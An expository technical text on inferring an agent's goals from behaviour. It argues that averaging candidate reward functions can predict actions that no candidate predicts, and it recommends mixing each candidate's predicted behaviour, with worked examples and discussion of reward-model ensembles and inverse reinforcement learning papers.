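Choices between lotteries can reveal the relative gaps between rewards. An observer could offer the agent either the middle door for certain or a lottery that opens the left door with probability p and the right door otherwise. Under candidate 1, the agent is indifferent at p = 0.6. If the middle door were worth 0.4, the agent would be indifferent at p = 0.4, so the observer could distinguish the two cases. But multiplying all the rewards by 10 doesn't change the point of indifference. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for sequences of choices, preferences between lotteries don't determine the scale of the reward, some shaping, or the reward of anything the agent can't reach.

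A Boltzmann agent reveals the scale too, if the observer knows β. Under candidate 1 with β = 2, the agent opens the left door 2.2 times as often as the middle one. The logarithm of 2.2 is 0.8, and dividing by β gives the true reward gap of 0.4. If the rewards were multiplied by 10, the agent would open the left door about 3,000 times as often as the middle one.

| Change to candidate 1 | Choice of an optimal agent | Choices between lotteries | Choices of a Boltzmann agent with known β |
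|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiply by 10 | Same | Same | Different |
| Lower the middle door to 0.4 | Same | Different | Different |

A person who makes errors can reveal more about their reward function than one who never does. Skalse and colleagues compare a person who always picks the better of two paths with one who makes Boltzmann errors. The first person's choices reveal only how the paths rank, while the second's also reveal how large the differences in reward are, because close calls produce more mistakes. Skalse and colleagues caution that this relies on unlimited data and on the errors having exactly the assumed form.

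It also relies on β, which nobody observes. Only the product of β and the reward appears in the formula, so an agent with β = 0.2 and rewards ten times as large behaves identically to one with β = 2. If an observer sets β = 2 for every candidate, the rewards share a unit, but that unit measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. Suppose a driver is equally likely to be a commuter who almost never takes a wrong turn or a tourist who often does. With a common β, the commuter's reward function has larger numbers and dominates the average.

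### A coin at the end of the level

Even with a common scale, averaging has trouble with features that always occur together, as it does with correlated predictors. In a hypothetical video game, a coin lies at the end of every level that the observer has watched. The observer models the agent's reward as one coefficient for getting the coin plus another for reaching the end. Three candidate reward functions fit equally well, and each has a weight of one third.

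| Coefficients (coin, end) | Reward for both | Coin only | End only | Choice if only one is reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | Coin |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | End |
| (2, −1) | 1 | 2 | −1 | Coin |
| Mean: (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | Coin |

The averaged reward fits the old levels as well as the candidates do. On a new level where the agent can reach either the coin or the end but not both, it predicts the coin with certainty, while the mixed prediction gives the end a probability of one third. (Researchers have trained real agents on levels of this kind, which a later section describes.)

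The mean also implies that the agent doesn't care about the end, which none of the evidence supports. The end's coefficient averages to zero because one candidate rewards reaching the end, another penalizes it and the third gives it no weight. If the agent can only walk to the end or stay put, the candidate that rewards reaching the end predicts that it will walk, and the one that penalizes it predicts that it will stay.

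The old levels determine only the sum of the two coefficients. Any pair (a, 1 − a) fits, so the mean depends on which pairs the observer includes, or on the prior. If the observer adds the candidate (−1, 2), the mean becomes (0.5, 0.5), which predicts indifference between the coin and the end of the level.

In the sage-grouse simulation, subtracting one habitat's coefficient from another's resolved the confusion, because the models gave the same value to every swap that could occur. Here the candidates still differ after subtraction. The coin is worth 1 more than the end under the first candidate, 1 less under the second and 3 more under the third. Nothing in the old levels can show which candidate is right.

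Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give another example of two reward functions that produce the same behavior until the environment changes. A user ranks three states A > B > C, and a learning system infers A > C > B. An agent trained on the inferred reward goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least favorite.

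The same ambiguity appears in real posteriors. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) tests an algorithm on 50 steps of behavior from a three-by-three grid. The agent starts in one corner, the episode ends at another corner with a reward of 10, and the square between them has a reward of -30. The posterior for the final corner included both positive and mildly negative rewards, because the agent might be heading there to escape from somewhere worse. The corner's reward could be negative only if other squares had negative rewards too.

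Averaging each of the nine squares separately loses that connection, which matters once someone adds an exit with a reward of 0. An agent that likes the corner will still walk to it, but an agent that went there only to escape will take the exit.

### Normalizing before averaging

The obvious fix for the scale problem is to put every reward function on the same scale before averaging. One rule assigns 0 to each candidate's worst outcome and 1 to its best. The three-door candidates already follow this rule, so the middle door still has the highest average reward.

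Now add a fourth door, worth −9 under candidate 1 and 0 under candidate 2, which neither agent would open. Candidate 1's rewards now run from −9 to 1, so rescaling them to the range from 0 to 1 gives 1 for the left door, 0.96 for the middle and 0.9 for the right. The averages across the two candidates become 0.5, 0.78 and 0.95, respectively. Adding the fourth door has changed the predicted choice from the middle door to the right one. Dividing each candidate's rewards by their standard deviation across the four doors has the same effect.

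Standard deviations also depend on which cases go into them. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) discusses this for language models trained on several rewards at once, such as accuracy, format and length. One existing method divides each reward by its standard deviation among the responses to a single prompt. If four responses are all correctly formatted and have length scores between 0.61 and 0.76, the format reward has no effect, and the division inflates the small differences in length score. Dividing by the standard deviation across the whole batch of prompts instead keeps those differences small, even though the rewards and their intended weights are the same.

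Shaping causes more trouble because it can make the raw rewards arbitrarily large without affecting behavior. Normalizing a heavily shaped candidate therefore shrinks the differences that matter to the agent until they have almost no effect on the average. So unless the observer removes the shaping first, normalizing to correct for rescaling can invalidate the one result that supported averaging for sequences of choices.

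Gleave and colleagues do this as part of a distance between reward functions that they call EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. They begin by converting each reward function to a canonical form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Capital S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn at random from distributions the analyst chooses. Shaping with a higher Φ(s) lowers the first term and raises −R(s, A, S′) by the same amount. A higher Φ(s′) raises the first term and lowers γR(s′, A, S′) by the same amount. The final term cancels the remaining constants. So two reward functions that differ only by shaping have the same canonical form.

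The second step removes the scale by computing the correlation ρ between two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions. The distance between the reward functions is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 if they differ only by shaping and positive rescaling, and 1 if one is the negative of the other.

The distances between the coin candidates depend heavily on the chosen transitions. Each candidate involves only one choice, so the distance depends only on the correlation. On the old levels the agent gets either both the coin and the end or neither, so all three candidates are at distance 0 from one another. If the analyst instead gives equal odds to getting the coin alone, the end alone or neither, the distance between (1, 0) and (2, −1) is 0.17, while (0, 1) is 0.87 from the first and 0.94 from the second.

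Gleave and colleagues suggest using the distance to group reward models from different methods. An observer could also use it to apply Cade's rule that estimates should be averaged only if they cluster around a single peak. The coin candidates would fail this test, and so would the original door candidates, which are 0.99 apart.

An analyst who uses EPIC to set a common scale still has to choose the distributions. Different choices give canonical forms that differ by shaping and have different standard deviations. Gleave and colleagues found in their experiments that the distance was robust to the choice of transitions. That supports using EPIC as a distance, but it may not be enough for setting a scale, because in the doors example a factor of 1.5 changes the predicted choice.

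The canonical form requires rewards for arbitrary combinations of states and actions, including impossible ones. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward function can be inaccurate for combinations its training data didn't cover. *STARC* (2023) proposes another family of distances and proves that no distance built like EPIC is "sound". If a distance is sound, a small distance between two reward functions guarantees that optimizing one instead of the other loses little reward, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies in the environment.

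An agent's behavior can't be used to determine which normalization is right, because an optimal agent acts the same way under all of them. Each normalization sets how much of candidate 2's reward is worth one unit of candidate 1's. But the candidates are competing descriptions of one agent's goal. If one of them is true, the agent has only that goal and never trades it off against the other.

### When the candidates estimate one quantity

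Walker defended averaging coefficients by arguing that all the models estimate the same effect, each with its own error. For rewards, this defense works best when the numbers have a meaning independent of the agent's choices. If five inspectors estimate, in dollars, a delivery driver's bonus for each route, averaging their estimates is sensible because the unit is fixed and their errors may partly cancel.

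Reward models for language models come fairly close to this. A reward model is a network that scores responses, usually after training on people's judgments of which of two responses is better. The standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y₂ preferred to y₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))))

For a given prompt x, a gap of 1 in the score r always means odds of 2.7 to 1 that the higher-scoring response is preferred. This fixes the unit, so several reward models trained on the same judgments estimate the same gaps.

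*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when no set of scores reproduces people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on how often each response appears in the data.

Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 90% of the time, and A to C only 60% of the time. The corresponding reward gaps are 2.2, 2.2 and 0.4, which are inconsistent because the gap between A and C should be the sum of the first two, 4.4. If C appears in nearly every comparison, the best fit puts A about 0.4 above C and B about 2.2 above C, so B beats A. If B appears in nearly every comparison instead, the best fit puts A above B. Two reward models trained on these two datasets would disagree even with unlimited data, and their average wouldn't estimate any well-defined quantity. Draper's objection applies here too, because the meaning of each number depends on what else was in the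 data.

The doors are a worse case because only one of the two candidate reward functions is right, and both rank the middle door second. The middle door leads in the average only as a result of combining them. An observer who has settled on units can still call the averaged reward an estimate of the true reward at each door, and it is the best one available by squared error.

### Averaging learned reward models

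Developers often combine several reward models, usually by averaging their scores, to make it harder for a language model to exploit the mistakes of any one of them. The training data determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so each model's scores can include a different constant for each prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, proves that adding these constants doesn't change the predicted preferences.

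These constants don't affect which response has the highest mean score, but they can change which has the highest median. Suppose two reward models score response A one point above response B, and a third scores it three points below. If all three give B a score of 0, A's median score is 1 and A wins. Subtracting 10 from the first model's scores and adding 10 to the second's changes B's scores to −10, 10 and 0, with a median of 0, and A's to −9, 11 and −3, with a median of −3. B now wins, although the difference between A's and B's scores is the same as before in each model. A's mean score is a third of a point below B's in both cases.

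Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) therefore center the scores during training by penalizing the squared sum of the two scores in each comparison. Models trained on direct ratings of single responses don't need this, because the ratings already fix the constant.

Centering doesn't make reward models agree where they have no data. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, combining five random seeds for the initial training on general text with five for the later training on preferences. On a summarization task, the accuracies of their largest models clustered tightly around 71%. Yet when two of these models with different initial seeds each chose the best of 16 new summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. The preference judgments used in training hadn't determined how the models would score new responses.

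Combining five reward models gave better results than using one, and combining models with different initial seeds worked best. Combining them didn't help with mistakes that all five shared. Language models trained against the combined scores still wrote summaries that were too long when the goal was quality and too short when the goal was factual accuracy.

Running several large reward models takes a lot of computation. In *WARM* (short for "weight averaged reward models"), Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) average the networks' weights, or parameters, instead of their scores, which leaves a single network to run. This resembles averaging the coefficients of a nonlinear model, and there is an extra reason to expect it to fail. Swapping two internal units of a network, together with their connections, leaves every score the same. If one network's first unit detects politeness and its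 second detects accuracy, and another network has them the other way round, both units in the averaged network detect a blend of the two.

Ramé and colleagues avoid this by starting all the networks from the same pre-trained model. Further training then moves the parameters only a little, so corresponding units keep similar roles. Over short distances a smooth function is also nearly straight, which gives

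r at (φ₁ + φ₂)/2 ≈ ½ (r at φ₁) + ½ (r at φ₂)

where φ₁ and φ₂ are the parameters of the two networks. In their tests the two kinds of averaging had almost the same accuracy on new summaries. They note that parameter averaging doesn't work for networks trained from scratch, even when these share the same random starting values.

Averaging the parameters sometimes works better than averaging the scores. When Ramé and colleagues swapped a quarter of the training labels, the parameter average memorized fewer of the wrong labels than the score average did and was more accurate on new kinds of summaries. They explain this with a simplified two-layer network, in which a feature that a training run learns with probability p counts in proportion to p in the score average but to p² in the parameter average. A quirk that half the runs learn counts for 0.25 instead of 0.5, while a feature that every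 run learns keeps its full influence. In a test with an AI judge, a language model trained with the parameter average (WARM) beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time.

Eisenstein and colleagues point out that WARM combines only models with the same initial training, which are the most likely to share mistakes. In the group's own tests, more diverse models did best, but those models have no common starting point. Developers can average their scores but have no reason to expect that averaging their parameters will work.

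Other researchers apply the idea to the language models themselves. *Rewarded soups* (2023) trains one copy for each of several rewards and then averages the copies' parameters. The averaged model sometimes does better than a single model trained on a weighted sum of the rewards, which the paper tentatively attributes to the stabilizing effect of averaging. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) goes beyond averaging and extrapolates in parameter space to control the behavior of models that write code.

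## Why an averaged reward can predict what no candidate predicts

Suppose the observer has settled on a common scale, so that rescaling a candidate can no longer change the forecast. Averaging the rewards and averaging the predictions still give different results, because behavior isn't a linear function of reward. As the reward behind one door rises, an optimal agent ignores the change until that door becomes the best one, then switches to it completely. A Boltzmann agent switches more smoothly, but its response is still nonlinear.

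### A fairly reliable agent at the doors

Take a Boltzmann agent with β = 10, which opens its favorite door 98% of the time. The probabilities in the three-door example are then:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.00004 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.00004 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| Mixed prediction | 0.491 | 0.018 | 0.491 |
| Prediction from the averaged reward | 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.212 |

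Both candidates give the middle door a probability of 0.018, and so does the mixed prediction. The averaged reward gives it 32 times as much, which makes it a poor forecast. Whichever goal the agent has, it will almost certainly open the left or the right door, but the averaged reward gives each of those only 0.212. An observer who knew nothing about the agent would make a better forecast by giving each door a probability of one third.

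The size of the error depends on how reliable the agent is:

| β | Middle door, mixed prediction | Middle door, averaged reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.335 | 0.336 |
| 2 | 0.284 | 0.379 |
| 10 | 0.018 | 0.576 |
| 20 | 0.0003 | 0.787 |

An agent with β = 0.1 chooses almost at random, and the two procedures agree. At β = 2, they already disagree about which door the agent is most likely to choose. So in this example, the better the agent is at getting what it wants, the worse the averaged reward predicts its behavior.

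### Two opinion pools

For a single choice with a shared β, the averaged reward also combines the candidates' predictions, but with a different kind of mean. Write candidate i's prediction as πᵢ(a) = exp(βRᵢ(a)) / Zᵢ, where Zᵢ is the sum in the Boltzmann formula. Raise each prediction to the power of its weight and multiply:

π₁(a)^w₁ × π₂(a)^w₂ = exp(β(w₁R₁(a) + w₂R₂(a))) / (Z₁^w₁ × Z₂^w₂)

The numerator on the right is the one for a Boltzmann agent with the averaged reward. The denominator is the same for every action, so it cancels when the observer rescales the results to sum to one. Averaging the rewards is therefore the same as taking the weighted geometric mean of the predicted probabilities and rescaling, whereas mixing takes the arithmetic mean.

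The geometric mean is 0.0066 for the left door, where the two probabilities are 0.982 and 0.00004, and it is the same for the right door. For the middle door it is 0.018. The three numbers add up to 0.031, so rescaling them to sum to 1 multiplies each by 32, which raises the middle door's 0.018 to 0.576.

Statisticians who combine experts' forecasts call the arithmetic version a linear opinion pool and the geometric version a logarithmic opinion pool. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the logarithmic pool as an average of the experts' log-odds. The ecologists' shortcut of averaging the coefficients of two logistic models was also a logarithmic pool.

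Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, compare the linear pool to a logical "or" and the logarithmic pool to an "and". The linear pool gives an outcome a fairly high probability if any candidate with a substantial weight makes it likely, while the logarithmic pool does so only if no candidate makes it very unlikely. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this a veto. If one forecaster with a positive weight gives an outcome zero probability, so does the logarithmic pool.

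Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, wanted a policy that met two goals at once. They trained a simulated arm to push a cylinder to a line on a table, where anywhere along the line would do, and separately trained it to push the cylinder to a second line that crosses the first. Averaging the two sets of action values gave a policy that pushed the cylinder to the crossing point. But if an arm had only one of these goals and an observer didn't know which, the cylinder could end up anywhere along either line.

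The veto is odd for prediction, as the doors example shows. The natural logarithm of the ratio of the middle door's probability to the left door's is −4 under candidate 1 and +6 under candidate 2. The average is +1, so the averaged reward makes the middle door 2.7 times as likely as the left. Candidate 2 determines which door is more likely, even though an agent with that goal would hardly ever open either.

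*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) reviews a theorem about linear pools, which mix forecasts by taking a weighted average of their probabilities. If there are more than two possible outcomes and the pool must accept any set of forecasts, only linear pools meet two conditions: the pool agrees with the forecasters when they all agree on everything, and the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities they give to that event. Averaging the rewards breaks the second condition. Both candidates give the middle door a probability of 0.018, but the averaged reward gives it 0.576 because of what the candidates predict about the other doors.

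Dietrich and List don't think the second condition is always desirable. In their view, linear pooling is defensible as a fair procedure but not as a way of finding the truth. An example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* shows why. A monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under bed 1, sees nothing, and reports probabilities of 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98% for beds 1, 2 and 3. Another looks under bed 2 and reports 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. The monster is almost certainly under bed 3. The linear pool gives bed 3 only 49.98%, while the logarithmic pool gives it 94.6%.

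The veto is correct in the monster example because both experts have looked, and each has real evidence against one bed. Candidate goals differ from the experts' reports because at most one of the goals is true. If the agent has candidate 1's goal, candidate 2's low probability for the left door is no evidence against that door. The monster example would resemble the doors if exactly one expert had looked and the other had made up a report. Someone who couldn't tell which one had looked should then give bed 3 a probability of 49.98%, as the linear pool does.

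Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, state the general condition. Averaging probabilities is correct when an unobserved variable determines which of several cases applies:

P(Y) = Σ_z P(z) P(Y | z)

If z is the agent's goal and Y its action, the mixed prediction is the probability of Y given z, averaged over the observer's beliefs about z. The geometric pool is exact in some situations, for instance when the two reports being combined repeat the same evidence, but an observer who is unsure which single goal an agent has is not in any of them.

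The same conclusion follows from a measure of forecasting error called the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_a p(a) log(p(a) / q(a))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ q) measures how much log probability a forecaster loses on average by forecasting q when the outcomes really follow p. Razafindralambo and colleagues note that the linear pool is the q that minimizes the average of KL(pᵢ ‖ q), while the logarithmic pool is the q that minimizes the average of KL(q ‖ pᵢ). An observer cares about the first average, because q is the forecast and the behavior will come from one of the pᵢ.

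They also prove that both pools give any outcome a log probability at least as high as the average of the candidates' log probabilities. This guarantee is reassuring when the candidates are similar, but it is very weak in the door example. If the agent opens the left door, the guarantee only requires the pool to give that door a probability above 0.0066.

According to *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015), the logarithmic pool also keeps the ratio between two outcomes the same when other outcomes are removed. This is convenient but can give the wrong prediction. If someone locks the left door, the averaged reward still makes the middle door 2.7 times as likely as the right one, so the middle door's probability becomes 0.73. The mixed prediction has to be recalculated. An agent with candidate 1's goal now takes the middle door instead of the left, while one with candidate 2's goal still goes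 right, so the middle door's probability rises from 0.018 to 0.51. The rise is correct because the lock changes the plans of only one of the two possible agents.

### When the agent makes several choices

When the agent makes more than one choice, the averaged reward can contradict a prediction that all the candidates make with certainty. Suppose the agent first picks between two corridors, one leading to the left and right doors and the other only to the middle door, and there is no discounting. An optimal agent takes the two-door corridor under both candidates, to open the left door under candidate 1 and the right door under candidate 2. Under the averaged reward, the left and right doors are each worth 0.5, so an optimal agent takes the other corridor to open the middle door, which is worth 0.6.

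For a Boltzmann agent with β = 10, each candidate gives the two-door corridor a probability of 0.98, but the averaged reward gives it 0.27. No pool of the two first-step predictions could produce 0.27, since the geometric mean of 0.98 and 0.98 is 0.98.

The cause is a property of the optimal value, V*(R), which is the highest expected total reward that any policy can achieve under the reward function R. For a fixed policy, the expected total is linear in R. The optimal value is the maximum of many such linear functions, one for each policy, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. Therefore

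V*(w₁R₁ + … + wₙRₙ) ≤ w₁V*(R₁) + … + wₙV*(Rₙ)

The policy that is best for the averaged reward earns the weighted mean of what it earns under each candidate. Under each candidate, it can earn at most what that candidate's best policy earns. The best total under the averaged reward is therefore at most the weighted mean of the candidates' best totals, and the two are equal only if a single policy is best for every candidate. Choi and Kim prove that the values of individual actions are also convex in the reward.

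In the two-door corridor, the left side of the inequality is 0.5 and the right side is 1. In the middle corridor, both sides are 0.6. So the averaged reward undervalues actions after which agents with different goals would act differently, and gives full value to actions after which they would all do the same thing. Its value for the two-door corridor is that of an agent that must choose a door without knowing its own goal, whereas a real agent with one of these goals would know which door to choose.

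Robotics researchers have measured this gap for a different purpose. They want a robot that has learned two tasks to do both at once without retraining, and they describe the combined task with the averaged reward. One shortcut is to average the action values from the two tasks. Haarnoja and colleagues prove that, for agents with a bonus for randomness, this average is never lower than the correct value under the averaged reward. They also bound the excess by how much the two policies differ in later states. *Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the excess is zero for a single choice and grows with the number of steps.

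Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, worked out the excess exactly. For two equally weighted tasks it is

C(s, a) = −(γ/β) E[ log Σ_b √(π₁(b | s′) π₂(b | s′)) exp(−β C(s′, b)) ]

where s′ is the next state, b runs over the actions available there, and π₁ and π₂ are the policies for the two tasks. If the policies prefer different actions in s′, the square root is small for every b and C is large. In the two-door corridor with β = 10, the average of the values is 1.00 and C is 0.43. That leaves 0.57, less than the 0.6 in the other corridor.

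Hunt and colleagues also built larger problems of the same kind. In one, a point moves around a plane. The first task gives a reward of 1 in a green square, the second gives 1 in a red square, and both give 0.75 in a yellow square elsewhere. Agents trained on either task prefer to move left and down from the center. The best policy for the averaged reward goes up to the yellow square, where the averaged reward is 0.75, compared with 0.5 in the green or red square. This is correct for their purpose, because they want the agent to do well on both tasks together. But it would nearly always be wrong as a forecast of what an agent that learned only one of the tasks would do.

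### Why past behavior can hide the problem

If every candidate fits the agent's past behavior exactly and the environment stays the same, the average will always pass a test on that behavior, so the test can't catch a bad average.

A policy π is optimal if the agent can never gain by deviating from it once and then returning to it:

Q^π(s, π(s)) ≥ Q^π(s, a) for every state s and action a

Here Q^π(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. With π and the environment fixed, both sides are linear in the reward function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) searches for a reward function using linear inequalities of this kind as constraints. If two reward functions satisfy all the inequalities, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either one. The reward functions that make π optimal therefore form a convex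 cone, so a weighted average of them also makes π optimal.

Another way to see this is to write out what the fitting reward functions look like. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) splits each of them into two terms, one of which is potential shaping. For the average, over next states, of the reward for taking action a in state s, the split is

R(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − D(s, a)

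where V is the value of each state and D is what the agent would lose by choosing a. D is zero for the actions the agent takes and never negative for the others. Averaging several reward functions of this form gives another of the same form, with V and D averaged.

The averaged reward can even leave fewer actions tied for best than some of the candidates do. An action ties with the agent's actual choice under the averaged reward only if it ties under every candidate that has a positive weight. A constant reward function makes all actions tie, but averaging it with a more informative candidate breaks those ties. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) proves a geometric version of this: a reward function on the boundary of the cone may make more behavior optimal than necessary, but one in the interior does not.

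Boltzmann agents give the observer no better protection. If all the candidates reproduce the observed action probabilities exactly, with the same β, their average does too.

But the cones depend on the environment, because the inequalities depend on where the actions lead. With the lever that opened the left or right door at random, candidate 1, candidate 2 and their average all lie in the cone for pulling the lever. When the lever is gone and the agent can choose a door, candidate 1 lies in the cone for the left door, candidate 2 in the cone for the right door, and their average in the cone for the middle door. The usual precaution of testing on held-out data would not reveal this disagreement if those data also came from the lever.

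*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) stresses that uncertainty about the reward shows where the observer has no demonstrations to go on. The full posterior retains this warning, but the averaged reward discards it. An observer could keep it by working out what each candidate predicts in the new environment and averaging the rewards only if the predictions agree, but this takes nearly all the work that mixing requires.

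### Choi and Kim's experiments

Candidates in real posteriors often don't fit the data exactly. A Boltzmann agent takes every action with some probability, so no finite amount of behavior completely rules out a reward function. Reward functions outside the cone therefore keep some weight and can move the average outside it too.

This happened in Choi and Kim's five-state chain, where only the rewards at the two ends were unknown. The calculation here uses their discount factor of 0.9 and assumes that an agent that tries to move past either end stays where it is. By the inequalities, the action seen in the data is best in the leftmost state only if the reward at the right end is at least 3.9 times the reward at the left end. In the next state, the ratio must be at least 2.0. The true ratio is 10.

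Choi and Kim restricted both rewards to the range from 0 to 1. With a uniform prior, only 13% of the prior probability meets the stricter condition. Their other prior is centered on the true rewards of 0.1 and 1, but its standard deviation is 1, so it is nearly flat over the allowed range, where its means are 0.47 and 0.54. The data therefore have to move the average a long way. They moved it far enough for the second state but not the first with this prior, and far enough for neither state with the uniform prior.

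So Choi and Kim are right, at least for their chain, to blame the candidates that don't fit. Without them, the average would have stayed in the cone. But removing candidates that don't fit wouldn't help in the doors example, where both candidates fit the lever data perfectly.

Choi and Kim did not test mixed predictions. For an optimal agent, mixing would give the correct action in the leftmost state a probability equal to the posterior weight of the reward functions that meet the 3.9 condition. If that weight were below one half, the wrong action would also be more likely under the mixed prediction, but not certain.

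What they did test, on larger problems, was the averaged reward against the single most probable reward function. The first set of problems were square grids in which every move had a 30% chance of failing and sending the agent in a random direction. They divided each grid into regions, and the task was to infer the reward in each region from ten runs of 50 steps by an optimal agent. They trained a policy on the inferred reward and measured how much true reward it lost compared with the best policy:

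| Grid and number of regions | Average, uniform prior | Most probable, uniform prior | Average, correct prior | Most probable, correct prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24, 36 regions | 1.38 | 0.13 | 2.21 | 0.16 |
| 24 × 24, 144 regions | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 32 × 32, 64 regions | 0.35 | 1.63 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 32 × 32, 256 regions | 2.24 | 1.34 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The "correct" prior is the Gaussian distribution from which Choi and Kim drew the true rewards. They report no results for the averaged reward on their two largest problems, which have 576 and 1,024 regions.

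They write that the most probable reward function was "consistently better", both in lost reward and in distance from the true reward function. Their figures support this only for the correct prior. With the uniform prior, the averaged reward function lost less reward on one of the four problems and was closer to the true reward function on all four. On the 24 × 24 grid with 36 regions, for example, its distance was 3.27, compared with 4.45 for the most probable reward function.

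The averaged reward function is the best estimate of the true one by squared error, but a small error in the reward can change the behavior, and a large error may leave it unchanged. On that grid, the average was closer to the true reward function and still lost ten times as much reward.

Their simulated car race gives a clearer example. A fast driver gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0.1 for each step at high speed on the track. These values were 0.96 and 0.32 in the averaged reward, and 1.00 and 0.29 in the most probable reward function. The fast driver needed about 20 steps to reach the goal. The policy trained on the most probable reward function needed 25, and the one trained on the averaged reward needed 33 because it spent longer driving fast around the track. For a slow driver, who was rewarded for low speed and penalized for leaving the track, both methods recovered the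 right behavior.

Later papers mostly repeat the warning. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, and *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) both state that using the posterior mean "may not be a good idea". *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) presents the average and the most probable reward function as two ways to estimate the expert's reward. Both estimates are single reward functions, but an observer who wants to predict behavior doesn't have to choose just one.

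### When the two procedures agree

The two procedures give the same forecast when all the candidates predict the same behavior in the given environment and fit it exactly. They nearly agree when the differences between the candidates' rewards are small compared with the randomness in the agent's choices. In the doors example, doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 makes the gap between the two forecasts about four times as large, so the gap shrinks quickly as β approaches zero.

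The two procedures can also agree on the most likely action but give it different probabilities. If candidate 1's weight rises to 0.7, the averaged reward is highest at the left door, so both procedures favor that door. For an optimal agent, though, the averaged reward predicts the left door with probability 1, while the mixed prediction gives it a probability of 0.7.

With only two actions and two equally weighted candidates, both procedures always predict the same most likely action for a Boltzmann agent making a single choice. If one candidate gives an action a probability of 0.3 and the other gives it 0.8, mixing the predictions yields 0.55 and averaging the rewards yields 0.57. Tammet and colleagues, who use the same two numbers, warn that a test which checks only the favored answer can't distinguish such rules. With three candidates, the two procedures can favor different actions. If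 two candidates give an action 0.2 and a third gives it 0.99, with equal weights, the mixed prediction is 0.46 and the averaged reward gives 0.65.

For any quantity that is linear in the reward, such as the expected total reward of a fixed policy, averaging the candidate rewards first gives the same result as computing the quantity for each candidate and then averaging.

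## How to mix predicted behavior correctly

Because behavior isn't linear in reward, an observer has to work out what each candidate predicts before averaging anything. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, write the calculation as two equations. The first gives the weights:

P(goal | past actions, environment) ∝ P(past actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

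The second gives the forecast:

P(next actions | past actions, environment) = Σ_goal P(next actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | past actions, environment)

In practice this takes four steps.

1. List the candidate goals and weight them by how well they explain the agent's past behavior.
2. For each candidate, work out the policy of an agent with that goal in the new environment.
3. Multiply each candidate's predicted probabilities by its weight and add them up.
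4. When the agent acts, multiply each weight by the probability that the candidate gave to that action, rescale the weights to sum to one, and return to step 3.

Mixing predicted behavior never adds the candidates' rewards together, so the candidates don't need a common reward scale or a common β. This solves the problem of the driver who might be a commuter or a tourist.

For the three doors with β = 2 and equal starting weights, the procedure gives:

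| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Forecast at the start | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Forecast after the agent opens the left door once | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

If the agent had opened the middle door instead, the forecast would not have changed, because both candidates gave that door the same probability.

Step 2 lets the observer predict behavior in places where nobody has watched the agent. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) had already used inferred goals to predict what an agent will do when the constraints of its environment change.

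### A corridor with two possible goals

Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a corridor. Its goal is either three steps to the left or three steps to the right, and an observer gives each possibility a weight of one half. The agent makes no mistakes, so under either goal the observer predicts that it will arrive in three steps. There are two easy ways to combine these predictions incorrectly.

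One way to combine the predictions is to average the predicted positions. After three steps the agent is at −3 under one candidate reward function and at +3 under the other, so the average is 0. The observer then expects to find the agent in the center, although neither candidate predicts that it will stay there. Waiting in the center still makes sense for an observer who wants to keep the squared distance to the agent small, because that distance is certain to be 9 there. At either end it would be 0 or 36, which averages 18. But a robot that steered around the agent's average position would avoid the empty center and might drive straight into the agent at one of the ends.

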